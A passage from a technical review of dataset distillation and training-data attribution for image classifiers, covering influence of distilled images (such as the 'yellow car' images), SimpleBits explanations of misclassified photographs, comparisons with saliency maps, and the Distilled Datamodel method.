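That experiment used ordinary inputs, not synthetic ones, but it limits what anyone can conclude from distilled images with soft labels. A memorised item may be invisible in every image and still affect the model trained on them. Soft labels can also account for most of a distilled set's accuracy. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used method, SRe2L, with 50 images per class on ImageNet-1K. Models trained on its images reached 9.8% accuracy with hard labels and 52.6% with many soft labels per image. Training on random real photographs with the same kind of soft labels gave 58.1%.

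### Distilled sets that capture later learning

Larger distilled sets cover more of the training process. When Yang and colleagues varied the size of the BPTT set, the curvature peaked at around step 50 with one image per class and after step 100 with 50 images per class. Du and colleagues report a similar pattern for trajectory matching on CIFAR-10. Their best results came from matching the first 2 passes of real training with one image per class, the first 20 with 10 images per class, and the first 40 with 50 images per class.

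Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) report the strongest exception to the early-learning account in *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes and made distilled images that matched either the first or the second half of that training. Matching the first half worked better for small distilled sets, and matching the second half for large ones. After adjusting which part of training they matched to the size of the set and adding soft labels, they reached 85.5% accuracy with 1,000 images per class, compared with 84.8% for the full data. So distillation can capture later learning when the distilled set is large enough.

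Images that match early training blur the details of the object and blend it into the background, while those that match late training keep more texture in the animals and their surroundings. Two people could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the classifier uses texture just because their images matched different stages of training, even if both sets were the same size and made from the same photographs.

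But a set that equals the full data in accuracy is still a poor explanation. It contains 10,000 images, a fifth of the original collection and too many to study one by one. Guo and colleagues also note that late matching changes the starting photographs only slightly, so a viewer sees something close to a selection of real pictures. They start only from photographs that a trained network classifies correctly, which tends to exclude unusual ones. When Zhao and Zhang included this method in their privacy tests, the attack identified only 0.24% of the mislabelled photographs that had not served as starting images, so a set can evidently capture late features without capturing memorised items.

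It is also unclear how well late matching works for larger networks. On Tiny ImageNet, Dey and colleagues found that the trajectory-matching loss for the deeper network ResNet-18 was nearly the same across sets of real photographs that trained models of very different quality. Minimizing this loss would therefore give little guidance towards better images. However, Guo and colleagues obtained good CIFAR-10 sets with ResNet-18 at 1,000 images per class, so the problem may depend on the dataset or the size of the set.

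Dey and colleagues also confirm that easy material works best in small sets. With hard labels on ImageNet-1K, the best small selections of real photographs were easy ones, while larger selections benefited from harder ones. Of the five large-scale distillation methods they tested, only RDED, which builds its images from the pieces of real photographs that a classifier finds easiest, reliably did better than random photographs. With ten images per class, it reached 14.3% accuracy, against 5.1% for random photographs. With 100 per class, its lead was smaller, at 44.4% against 40.9%, and photographs selected for suitable difficulty did better than both, at 47.2%.

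Another way to capture later learning is to distil in stages, with a separate group of images for each part of training. Du and colleagues did this in 2023 and reduced the loss on hard photographs as well as easy ones. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) shows why adding images without such stages may achieve little. In existing distilled sets, the training signals from separate groups of images overlapped by 80% to 90%. Generating each new group to suit what the model had already learned reduced this overlap by 39.1%.

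Stages have also helped with collections of captioned photographs. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Phased Teacher Models* that earlier methods benefited from only the first 20% to 30% of training. They report that later training still provides useful guidance for images without captions.

Staged sets are useful for explanation because each image corresponds to a known period of training. Kinoshita and colleagues used stages in their proofs because this let them work out what the distilled data encode at each point. With photographs, researchers could train a network on the early groups, add the late ones, and record which test pictures it newly gets right. If the full-data model also learned most of these pictures late, the late groups would be a reasonable place to look for the features that ordinary distilled images leave out.

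## Yellow cars: measuring what each distilled image teaches

A hundred distilled images can hold much of what a network learns in its first pass through CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues gained little insight into what each image teaches by looking at it, so they studied influence, asking which real photographs a network handles worse when it trains without a particular distilled image. One distilled car mattered most for photographs of yellow cars, and another for cars in parking lots.

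### From a distilled image to a list of photographs

Yang and colleagues left out one distilled image at a time, retrained the network, and recorded how the loss changed on each of the 10,000 test photographs. Sorting the photographs by this change puts those that the omitted image helped most at the top. The 100 distilled images give a million influence values.

Most people would struggle to say what a distilled image contains, but they could say what the nine photographs it influences most have in common. For one plane distilled by trajectory matching, these photographs were mostly of stealth military aircraft in the sky, and for another they were of planes on the ground. Two of the planes made by distribution matching were linked to stealth aircraft, one against blue sky and the other against a white background. Some lists were mixed. Another plane from trajectory matching, for example,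 was linked to airliners over the ocean and red biplanes.

### Similarity, chance and the other 99 images

Visual similarity is a poor predictor of influence, so measuring it can't replace retraining. Yang and colleagues measured similarity as the distance between two images in the feature space of a ResNet-18 trained on real photographs. For one distilled car, the correlation between distance and influence was −0.2. Across all 100 distilled images, the correlations lay roughly between −0.4 and 0, so distance accounted for at most about 16% of the variation in influence. Still, the photographs with the very highest influence tended to resemble the distilled image.

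Chance is a more serious worry, because two training runs on the same data give different networks. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with a different random seed and compared the two sets of influences for each distilled image. The correlations ranged from about 0.4 to 1, and most were high.

This is better than earlier work would suggest. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the same quantity for 500 real CIFAR-10 photographs, again by retraining, in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. For each pair of training and test photographs, they tested whether the influence could be distinguished from the variation between runs. With random initial weights, the average p-value was 0.692, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Pairs with a consistent influence were rare.

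Distilled images may do better because each makes up a tenth of the data for its class, compared with about a fiftieth in that experiment. But the two tests also measure different things. A correlation over 10,000 photographs can be high even if the value for any one photograph is unreliable, and someone who wants to explain a single mistake needs that one value to be reliable.

In a third check, Yang and colleagues tested whether an image's influence depends on the rest of its set. They replaced the other 99 distilled images with 100 real photographs and trained with and without the distilled image. The new influences correlated with the old ones at about 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers conclude that influence is "not (too) dependent" on the other distilled images. That is fair for the upper end of the range, but at a correlation of 0.5, the two measurements share only a quarter of their variation.

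Class membership could explain part of the agreement in both checks. Suppose that leaving out a distilled car raises the loss on cars by 0.5 on average, has no average effect on other classes, and otherwise changes the loss only randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Cars make up a tenth of the test photographs, so the class difference contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.0225, and the random changes contribute 0.04. Two runs would then have a correlation of 0.0225/0.0625 = 0.36, even if the image had no stable effect on any particular kind of car. Correlations among cars alone would be more informative.

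A distilled image's class affects which photographs it influences most. Yang and colleagues found that the ten photographs each distilled image influenced most all came from its own class. The top 100 included several from other classes, but fewer than the top 100 for random real photographs.

### Linking images to attributes

To go beyond impressions of a few photographs, Yang and colleagues needed labels for attributes such as colour and setting, which CIFAR-10 lacks. They gave each photograph to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with the prompts "describe the object" and "describe the background". They then read the answers for the most influenced photographs and listed the attributes that kept coming up.

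A precision-recall curve measures how well an influence ranking picks out one attribute. After the first $k$ photographs in the ranking,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{yellow cars among the first }k}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{yellow cars among the first }k}{\text{all yellow cars}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 cars. If 50 of them were yellow and 15 of those ranked in the first 20, precision at that point would be 75% and recall 30%. A random ranking would have a precision of about 5% at every cutoff. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes a ranking in one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.05 for a random one in this example.

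Two of the BPTT images had notably higher curves for yellow cars than the rest, as did one of the trajectory-matching images. This test ranks only photographs of cars, so the class label can't explain the result.

The networks' accuracy on yellow cars fits the same pattern. Yang and colleagues report that the network trained on the BPTT images recognised 73% of them as cars, compared with 44% for trajectory matching, 27% for gradient matching and 2% for distribution matching. The first two methods also produce better networks in general, so they would probably have done better on cars of any colour. General accuracy doesn't explain the other two figures, because distribution matching gives a slightly better network overall than gradient matching but does far worse on yellow cars than random guessing, which would get 10% right.

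Accuracy on cars of other colours would show whether yellow is the problem. A more direct test would be to remove both BPTT images linked to yellow cars and see whether the 73% accuracy falls further than accuracy on other cars does.

The same analysis of all 100 BPTT images gave the following examples, which Yang and colleagues picked out as notable.

| Class of the distilled image | Attributes of the photographs it influences most |
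|---|---|
| Car | Yellow paint |
| Car | Garages and parking lots |
| Plane | Standing on the ground or a runway |
| Plane | Jets in the sky |
| Bird | In flight, with blue sky behind |
| Bird | Greenery, trees and grassy fields |
| Deer | Fields of grass or snow |
| Frog | Dark, muddy or rocky backgrounds |
| Boat | Moored boats, lakes and forests |

Eight of the nine entries mention the surroundings, so the network may be using backgrounds as a shortcut. The ranking alone can't establish this, because parked planes also differ from flying ones in angle and in visible parts such as the wheels, and the distilled image could be helping with those. Pasting the parked planes onto a blue sky and measuring the influence again would distinguish these explanations. The themes may also come partly from the real photographs from which the BPTT images started. Repeating the distillation from different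 photographs would show whether a "yellow car" image appears again.

It's unclear how many of the other 91 images have a theme that people could name. The nine include no cat, dog, horse or truck. A feature can only make the list if it appears in LLaVA's descriptions, so a texture with no everyday name would probably be left out. Yang and colleagues report no check of how accurately LLaVA described these pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide.

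The attributes were chosen from the same influenced photographs that were then used to draw the curves, so a chance pattern could look like a real theme. If 5% of cars are yellow, a random ranking has about a 1% chance of placing three or more of them in its top ten. With ten distilled cars and ten equally rare attributes, there are 100 chances for such a coincidence, and the probability of at least one is about two thirds. The yellow-car curves cover the whole ranking, so chance is a less likely explanation for them, but it might explain weaker themes. Choosing the attributes from one half of the test photographs and drawing the curves from the other half would remove the problem.

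### How the method would explain one mistake

Yang and colleagues used influence to interpret distilled images, not to explain errors. The following invented example illustrates how influence could explain errors.

Suppose a network trained on the BPTT images mistakes a yellow truck for a car, with a loss of 2.3 on that photograph. Leaving out one distilled car, image A, lowers the loss to 0.9. A's influence is therefore 0.9 − 2.3 = −1.4, which is negative because A pushed the network towards the error. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so leaving out A raises the probability of "truck" from about 10% to about 41%.

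Removing any distilled car leaves nine cars against ten trucks, and this imbalance alone may make the network less likely to answer "car". To explain A's influence of −1.4, we therefore need to compare it with the influence of each of the other nine cars on the same photograph. If theirs lie between −0.2 and 0.1, A's influence is unusually strong. If they are all near −1.4, the class imbalance is probably the cause.

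The experimenter next ranks real photographs from those A helps most to those it harms most. If the top of the list is full of yellow cars, A probably taught the network that yellow vehicles are cars. A distilled car mostly helps photographs of cars, so other trucks that it harms will be at the bottom, and if these are also yellow, that is further evidence. The experimenter could then recolour the original truck. If the network classifies a blue version as a truck, colour was part of the cause.

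These measurements should be based on more than one pair of runs. Suppose ten pairs with different seeds give an average influence of −1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is then 0.6/√10, or about 0.19, so the effect is clear. If the standard deviation were 4, the effect would be unclear. Repeating the measurement for all ten distilled cars takes 110 short runs.

An average can also hide changes in how much outcomes vary between runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that influence should describe the change in the whole spread of outcomes over many runs. In a small regression task, they found that removing one training example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. For the truck, it would help to record how often each answer wins with and without A, as well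 as the average loss.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains mistakes in a similar way, using real training images. In one example, a classifier mistook a sheep for a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep. A map of the second picture showed that the harm came from the region with the dog. A reader can understand these images by looking at them, but can understand image A only through the photographs it affects.

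### Whose mistake it is

The explanation of the truck is exact only for the distilled-data model, because its training data included A. The full-data model was not trained on A and may well classify the truck correctly. The BPTT network classifies about 58% of test photographs correctly, and a full-data network of this kind about 85%. Even if the BPTT network made every error that the full-data model makes, nearly two thirds of the BPTT network's errors would be on photographs that the full-data model classifies correctly.

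The first check is whether the full-data model makes the same mistake. If it does, "yellow vehicles are cars" is a hypothesis about that model, which recolouring the truck can test directly. If it doesn't, the explanation concerns a gap in the distilled set. The explanation might still apply to the full-data model early in training, when its predictions resemble those of the distilled-data model, but that would need a test on a saved early version.

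### Images that overlap or depend on each other

Two of the BPTT images were linked to yellow cars, so leaving them out one at a time is misleading. Suppose the loss on a yellow car is 0.3 with both images, 0.5 with one removed and 2.5 with both removed. Each image has an influence of 0.2, but together they have an influence of 2.2. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse an extreme version of this in an idealised model where training items fall into groups and one item is enough to teach the network its whole group. When every group has at least two items, the leave-one-out influence of every item is exactly zero, although removing a whole group would significantly harm the network's performance.

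The set is also small enough to test pairs of images. Ten distilled cars form 45 pairs, so retraining without each pair takes less than half as long as the original 101 runs. Testing all 4,950 pairs in the set would take about 49 times as long as those runs, which is still possible for a network that trains in 300 steps. Larger groups soon become too numerous to test in full.

Images can also reinforce each other. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive a formula for the interaction between two training items $a$ and $b$ in a simple classifier with two classes:

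$$\kappa(a,b)=(\sigma_a-y_a)(\sigma_b-y_b)\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle_M.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label (1 for car, 0 for truck), $\sigma$ is the predicted probability of "car", and the last factor measures how similar the two items are in their effect on the model. For two similar cars with predictions of 0.8 and 0.7, the first two factors are −0.2 and −0.3, so their product is positive and the cars are partly redundant. If the second item is instead a similar-looking truck with a prediction of 0.3, the product is negative, and the two items together help more than their separate influences suggest. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found both kinds of interaction among real CIFAR-10 training photographs, with redundancy between near-identical pictures and reinforcement between pictures of different classes.

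In the invented case, the network's mistake may come less from image A than from the lack of a yellow truck among the ten distilled trucks. If the set had included one, the network might have learned from A that yellow cars exist without concluding that yellow vehicles are cars. Leaving out images one at a time would never reveal this, because it only tests images already in the set. The experimenter would have to add a yellow truck and train again. A distilled truck would be better than a real photograph, since real photographs disrupt training on distilled sets.

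## Misclassified photographs: synthetic images that suggest why a prediction failed

Influence measured on a distilled set can explain the mistakes of a model trained on that set, but people usually want to understand the mistakes of the model trained on the full data. In 2022, Schirrmeister and colleagues adapted SimpleBits to explain these. Their version takes a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and one photograph it got wrong, and synthesises a simplified image that should contain little except what led to the wrong answer. In six published examples, the researchers guessed a cause from the simplified image and removed that cause from the photograph, and the classifier then gave the right answer.

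### Forgetting and restoring one prediction

The method weakens the trained network slightly, as if it had forgotten some of what it learned, and looks for the simplest image that would help restore one prediction. For a photograph $x$, it works as follows:

1. Record the network's prediction $h$, which gives a probability for each of the ten classes.
2. Multiply the weights by factors $s$ between 0.8 and 0.95. The prediction usually stays similar but becomes less confident.
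3. Measure how far the weakened network's prediction, $h_s(x)$, has moved from $h$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The gradient of this number with respect to $s$ shows which weights would have to grow back to restore the prediction.
4. Compute the same gradient for a synthetic image $x'$, keeping $h$ as the target.
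5. Adjust $x'$ to lower the loss

$$D\big(\nabla_s \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,h_s(x)),\;\nabla_s \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,h_s(x'))\big)+L_{\text{pred}}-\lambda\log p_G(x').$$

The first term compares the directions of the two gradients, layer by layer. It counts only factors with a negative gradient for the photograph, meaning those that would help restore the prediction if they increased. The second term, $L_{\text{pred}}$, is small when the original network and the weakened one each give the two images similar predictions. The third is the simplicity measure from the X-ray experiments. The procedure adjusts the list of numbers from which the generative model Glow produces the image, and it applies the first two terms to random blends of the photograph and the simplified image. The blending makes the procedure less likely to lose relevant information from the photograph.

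An invented one-layer classifier shows what the method keeps. The classifier tells frogs from cats by adding up contributions $w_ix_i$, and a positive total $z$ means "frog", with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. It mistakes a cat on a lawn for a frog because green colour contributes 4, mottled texture contributes 1 and pointed ears contribute −2. The total is 3, so the classifier is 95% confident. Shrinking every weight by 10% lowers the total to 2.7 and the confidence to 94%. If $h$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities of "frog" before and after shrinking, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the factor for feature $i$ is

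$$(p_s-h)\,w_ix_i.$$

The gradient is −0.062 for the colour, −0.016 for the texture and +0.031 for the ears. The method ignores the ears because their gradient is positive.

Suppose a synthetic image contains only green, with a contribution of 3. Both networks give it the same prediction as the photograph, so $L_{\text{pred}}$ is zero. The gradients for colour and texture point in the direction (4, 1) for the photograph and (3, 0) for the synthetic image. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.97, so the first term is only 0.03. Adding some texture could reduce it to zero, but the procedure leaves the texture out if it would add more than 0.03 to the simplicity term. The result is then a plain green image, which correctly suggests that colour was the main cause. It doesn't show the texture or that the ears counted against the wrong answer.

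This procedure adapts gradient matching by replacing the real training data with one photograph and the label with the network's prediction, whether or not it is correct.

But the network was never trained on the simplified image, because the procedure computes gradients without taking the training step. The procedure uses the original training pictures only indirectly, through the finished weights, so it can't identify which of them caused the mistake. Its advantage is that it applies directly to the model trained on the full dataset.

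### Six edited photographs

The six edits removed black dots, the top of a tree, colour, fine texture, a circle and, in the last photograph, colour again. Each time, the prediction changed to the true class. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest using the method this way in practice, by deriving several possible causes from the simplified image and then testing them on the real photograph.

Editing the photograph provides better evidence than the X-ray images did because it is an intervention. If painting out the dots and changing nothing else changes the classifier's answer, the dots affected that prediction, even if the person who suggested them misread the simplified image. But this doesn't show that the simplified image was needed, since someone looking at the photograph alone might also have suspected the dots.

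The researchers selected these examples and did not report a success rate. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper's other experiments was 91.2% accurate, so a classifier like it would get about 880 of the 10,000 test photographs wrong. The researchers also published uncurated simplified images for wrong and right predictions, but without suggested causes or edits. They call the edited photographs "control images", but these photographs test the suggested causes. A control would usually be an unrelated edit of equal size.

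All six edits removed something from the photograph, but some mistakes happen because something is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. SimpleBits would probably not reveal this, because it shows what supports the answer "cow", and the missing square would have supported "sheep".

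Suggested causes would be easier to test if they applied to many photographs. When Schirrmeister and colleagues simplified whole training sets, they noticed features that might be shortcuts, such as red texture in pictures classified as cars and blue in pictures classified as planes. They also chose these examples by eye, and they note that ordinarily trained classifiers may not use the same features. But removing the red from every picture classified as a car would show how often the prediction changes, which editing one photograph can't.

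### Comparison with saliency maps

Schirrmeister and colleagues used SimpleBits to make simplified versions of misclassified photographs, and placed them next to two kinds of heat map, or saliency map. Expected gradients estimates each pixel's effect from the network's gradients, averaged over comparisons with other pictures. Prediction difference hides small regions and records how the output changes. Both maps use red for evidence for the predicted class and blue for evidence against it. Schirrmeister and colleagues conclude that SimpleBits reveals more information than the maps.

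A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not whether their colour, texture or shape matters. Location might be enough to suggest the cause for the black dots, the tree top and the circle, but it would help much less with the other three photographs, where the edit removed colour or fine texture. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) makes a similar argument about brightness, contrast and noise, which can affect a whole picture.

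Saliency maps, however, show evidence against the prediction, which SimpleBits is designed to ignore. They also mark pixels in the actual photograph, whereas the content of a simplified image depends partly on Glow. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that methods relying on additional generative models neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. The comparison with SimpleBits also rests on the researchers' own reading of the pictures. They did not test whether other people could correctly name the cause of an error more often with one kind of explanation than the other.

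Neither approach is likely to reveal a missing feature. Bacha and George used Grad-CAM, a common method, to make a saliency map for one of the sheep that the classifier labeled a cow. The map mainly highlighted the sheep. They found the red square only by looking for the most influential training pictures and marking the important regions in them.

### How often unrelated edits correct a mistake

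The six successes would mean little if many other edits also corrected the predictions. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized and cropped each ImageNet photograph in 324 ways. The classifier ResNet-50 recognised 75.75% of the photographs with the standard crop and 96.78% in at least one of the 324 versions. At least 86% of its original mistakes therefore disappeared in some version, although nobody had suggested a cause for any of them.

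These crops are an imperfect control. Some cut out a distracting object, which may have been the real cause of the mistake, and 324 attempts are far more than a person would make. Chance alone doesn't explain the result, since 324 different random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one only 32.4% of the time. Crops can also introduce errors. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) found that averaging predictions over altered copies of a picture corrected some mistakes but made some correct predictions wrong.

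No one has measured the corresponding rate for the SimpleBits edits. If an arbitrary edit corrected 20% of mistakes, trying one on each of 880 misclassified photographs would give about 176 successes from which to choose six examples. With five independent attempts per photograph, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so an edit that weakens the wrong answer may often leave the right one ranked first.

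Large edits need particular care because removing the colour or fine texture changes nearly every pixel, and even very small changes can alter a prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) distinguishes useful counterfactual explanations, which change something a person can recognise, from adversarial examples, which can change the prediction with barely visible noise. Ideally, a counterfactual changes only one concept, but painting out a tree top may change the shape, colour and amount of fine detail together.

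Bacha and George used a suitable control for a related question. They ranked the pixels in CIFAR-10 training pictures by how important they seemed for a particular test photograph. They kept the top 20%, replaced the others with the dataset average and took one further training step on the result. The loss on the test photograph fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The difference was statistically clear over 1,000 pairs of pictures, but not when they kept 70% of the pixels. An equivalent test for SimpleBits would compare painting out the suspected dots with painting out equally large areas elsewhere.

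### Later tests with known causes

Pohland and Tomlin come closest to measuring how often synthetic images of this kind lead to the right cause. They studied pictures on which a classifier had low competency, an estimate of how likely it is to be right, so some may have been classified correctly. One classifier recognised types of terrain in a simulated lunar landscape, and another recognised German speed limit signs. For each classifier, they prepared 600 pictures with a known problem, 100 for each of six causes. They then synthesised similar images on which the classifier had high competency.

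Directly adjusting the pixels of the speed limit signs raised competency above the threshold in 98% of cases. But the resulting images often looked unrealistic, and Pohland and Tomlin judged that they generally did not correct the true cause of the low competency. So an edit can restore a classifier's confidence without revealing what was wrong. Three other methods, which used an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them), produced more realistic images that often did correct the cause.

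The researchers then asked LLaMA 3.2, a language model that accepts pictures, to explain the low competency, with and without one of the more realistic images. They checked each answer by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct explanations, with ranges for the three methods.

| Known cause | Lunar pictures, without synthetic image | Lunar pictures, with one | Road signs, without synthetic image | Road signs, with one |
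|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or sign | 8 | 21–28 | 2 | 0–1 |
| Brightness | 1 | 7–10 | 4 | 12–21 |
| Contrast | 6 | 8–13 | 0 | 1–3 |
| Saturation | 1 | 7–14 | 0 | 11–14 |
| Noise | 6 | 73–82 | 10 | 64–74 |
| Pixelation | 91 | 77–87 | 98 | 81 |
| Average | 19 | 35–37 | 19 | 29–31 |

The synthetic images helped, but about two thirds of the explanations were still wrong, and most of the improvement came from noise. After training on examples of correct explanations, the language model was right at least 98% of the time without any synthetic image, and adding one did not improve this. Pohland and Tomlin leave tests with people to future work. Their results with LLaMA may not hold for people, or for SimpleBits images.

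Other recent work evaluates the synthetic images differently. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) compares corrections to flower photographs by the number of pixels changed, the size of the changes and their distance from edges in the picture. A correction could score well on all three and still suggest the wrong cause of the error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) includes a brain scan in which a classifier missed a tumour, with an outline of the tumour drawn by a person and a near-minimal change that makes the classifier answer "tumour". Measuring how much the outline and the change overlap across many such scans would test whether the changes show what the classifier missed.

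### An experiment that would settle it

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) designed most of the experiment that SimpleBits needs. They trained 20 animal classifiers, each with a different planted shortcut. For example, one classifier saw only dogs in snow during training, so it misclassified dogs without snow. Their method searched a list of about 150 concepts for those that would correct a mistake if added to or removed from the network's internal features. The planted concept was among the top three for 95% of the misclassified pictures, compared with 4% for a control classifier with no planted shortcut and 2% for randomly chosen concepts.

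The method of Abid and colleagues chooses from a fixed list instead of making synthetic images, so its 95% doesn't measure how well people would interpret a SimpleBits image. The mistakes in their test also came from missing features, which SimpleBits is unlikely to show. A fair test would include features whose presence causes mistakes. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) plants these by relabelling training photographs that happen to contain a certain object. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which used the same approach, a fork made the classifier answer "cicada" in 30.8% of cases. Entrants had to produce images or captions to help crowdworkers identify such triggers.

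To test SimpleBits, researchers would collect mistakes caused by planted objects, confirm that removing the object corrects each one, and then take a random sample. People who didn't know which objects had been planted would try to name the cause of each mistake. Some would see only the photograph, and others would also see a saliency map, a simplified image from the classifier that made the mistake, or a simplified image from a control classifier without the planted object. SimpleBits would pass if simplified images from the classifier that made the mistake led to more correct answers than each of the alternatives.

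A second part would use ordinary mistakes, where nobody knows the cause. Readers would write down one likely cause per photograph before anyone tried an edit. Someone else would then make the edit suggested by that cause, as well as several unrelated edits of similar size. If the suggested edits corrected 60% of the mistakes and the unrelated ones 20%, the simplified images would probably be pointing to real causes, but they would be of little use if the unrelated edits corrected 55%.

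Each suggested edit should also be tried in several versions, because the result can depend on how the edit is made. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) calculates how often a change has the expected effect across different versions of the same picture. In one example, a classifier classified most artificially aged versions of a young face as old, but not the version without glasses or grey hair. Software could do much of the editing. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) already edits pictures to test what a classifier relies on, though it studies the classifier's general behaviour rather than single mistakes.

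## Tracing a prediction to groups of training images

SimpleBits can't trace a mistake back to the training images behind it. *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic images to do this. Each synthetic image is meant to make an already trained model forget one group of real training images, rather than to train a new model. An experimenter can then see how a prediction would change without that group.

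### The cost of exact answers

Leave-one-out retraining gives exact answers but is very slow on a full dataset. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used a CIFAR-10 network that they report trains in three to five minutes on one GPU. Leaving out each of the 50,000 photographs in turn would take that GPU roughly three to six months. Testing every pair would take another 1.25 billion runs.

Koh and Liang's influence functions replace this retraining with a formula. Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give a short derivation. Suppose that the training item $z_m$ counts for slightly more than the others, by an amount $\delta$. When training has finished, the gradients add up to zero:

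$$\sum_i\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_\delta)+\delta\,\nabla\ell(z_m;\theta_\delta)=0.$$

If $\hat\theta$ are the original weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, then for small changes $\theta_\delta-\hat\theta\approx-\delta H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_m;\hat\theta)$. Setting $\delta=-1$ removes the item, and the loss on a test image $x_t$ changes by about

$$\nabla\ell(x_t;\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_m;\hat\theta).$$

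A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. If the loss for an item $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, training finds the average. For the items 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and $H$ is 3. The gradient for the last item is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it moves the weight by −1, to 2. The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. With $n$ items, the formula divides by $n$, while the exact answer for removing $k$ of them divides by $n-k$. The difference is negligible for one item in 50,000 and about 1% for 500, but removing half the data has twice the estimated effect.

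The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. For a network with 10 million weights, $H$ has 100 trillion entries. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum where $H$ has an inverse, and a deep network may not reach one. Practical versions therefore approximate $H$, and their estimates often agree poorly with the results of retraining. The formula also depends on the training method. Ren and colleagues had to derive a new one for sharpness-aware training, which searches for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

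In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues proposed datamodels, which estimate how the training data affects a model's output. The experimenter trains many networks on random subsets of the training images, records each network's output for one test image, and fits a linear function that predicts the output from which training images were in the subset. According to Ye and colleagues, this takes thousands or tens of thousands of trained networks.

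### How the Distilled Datamodel works

The Distilled Datamodel, or DDM, keeps the linear function but avoids most of the training. It has four steps.

1. **Cluster the training data.** A pre-trained network turns each training image into a list of features, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the images of each class into ten clusters. MNIST and CIFAR-10 then have 100 clusters each, with about 600 and 500 images per cluster. Ye and colleagues work with clusters because removing a single image makes almost no difference.
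2. **Make one synthetic image per cluster.** The network trains normally on all the data, and the experimenter saves its weights $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_\tau$ along the way. If $T_k$ is a cluster and $S_k$ its synthetic image, the procedure adjusts the pixels of $S_k$ to reduce

$$\sum_t D\big(\nabla\mathcal L_{S_k}(\theta_{\tau-t}),\,-\nabla\mathcal L_{T_k}(\theta_t)\big).$$

3. **Imitate removal.** To remove a cluster, the experimenter fine-tunes the trained network on that cluster's synthetic image, which means training it a little further. To remove several clusters, the experimenter uses all their images.
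4. **Fit the attribution matrix.** The experimenter repeats the third step for many random choices of clusters and records the network's output $\tilde y(p)$ for the test image, where $p$ is a list with 1 for each cluster kept and 0 for each one removed. The matrix $W$ minimises $\sum_p\beta_p\|\tilde y(p)-Wp\|^2$, where the weights $\beta_p$ depend on how many clusters are missing. $W$ has one entry for each pair of cluster and class.

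The minus sign in the second step is the main idea. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the weights, so training on an image whose gradient is the opposite of the cluster's undoes the cluster's effect on the weights. Ye and colleagues call this reverse gradient matching. Their published algorithm slightly simplifies the formula by comparing the cluster's gradient at one saved point with the synthetic image's gradient a fixed number of points later.

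A two-step search for the most influential cluster takes 20 fine-tuning runs for CIFAR-10 instead of 100. It first uses a second set of synthetic images, one per class, to identify the class with the largest weight, then searches only that class's clusters. This can miss an important cluster in a class that matters little as a whole.

### An example with three clusters

Suppose a model with two weights classifies images as cars or trucks. Its score for one photograph of a yellow car is $2w_1-w_2$, and a positive score means "car". The weights start at zero, and the table shows how much each of three clusters of training images changes them.

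| Cluster | Effect on the weights | Weights without it | Score without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cars | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Other cars | (0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Trucks | (−0.1, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.6 | −0.6 |

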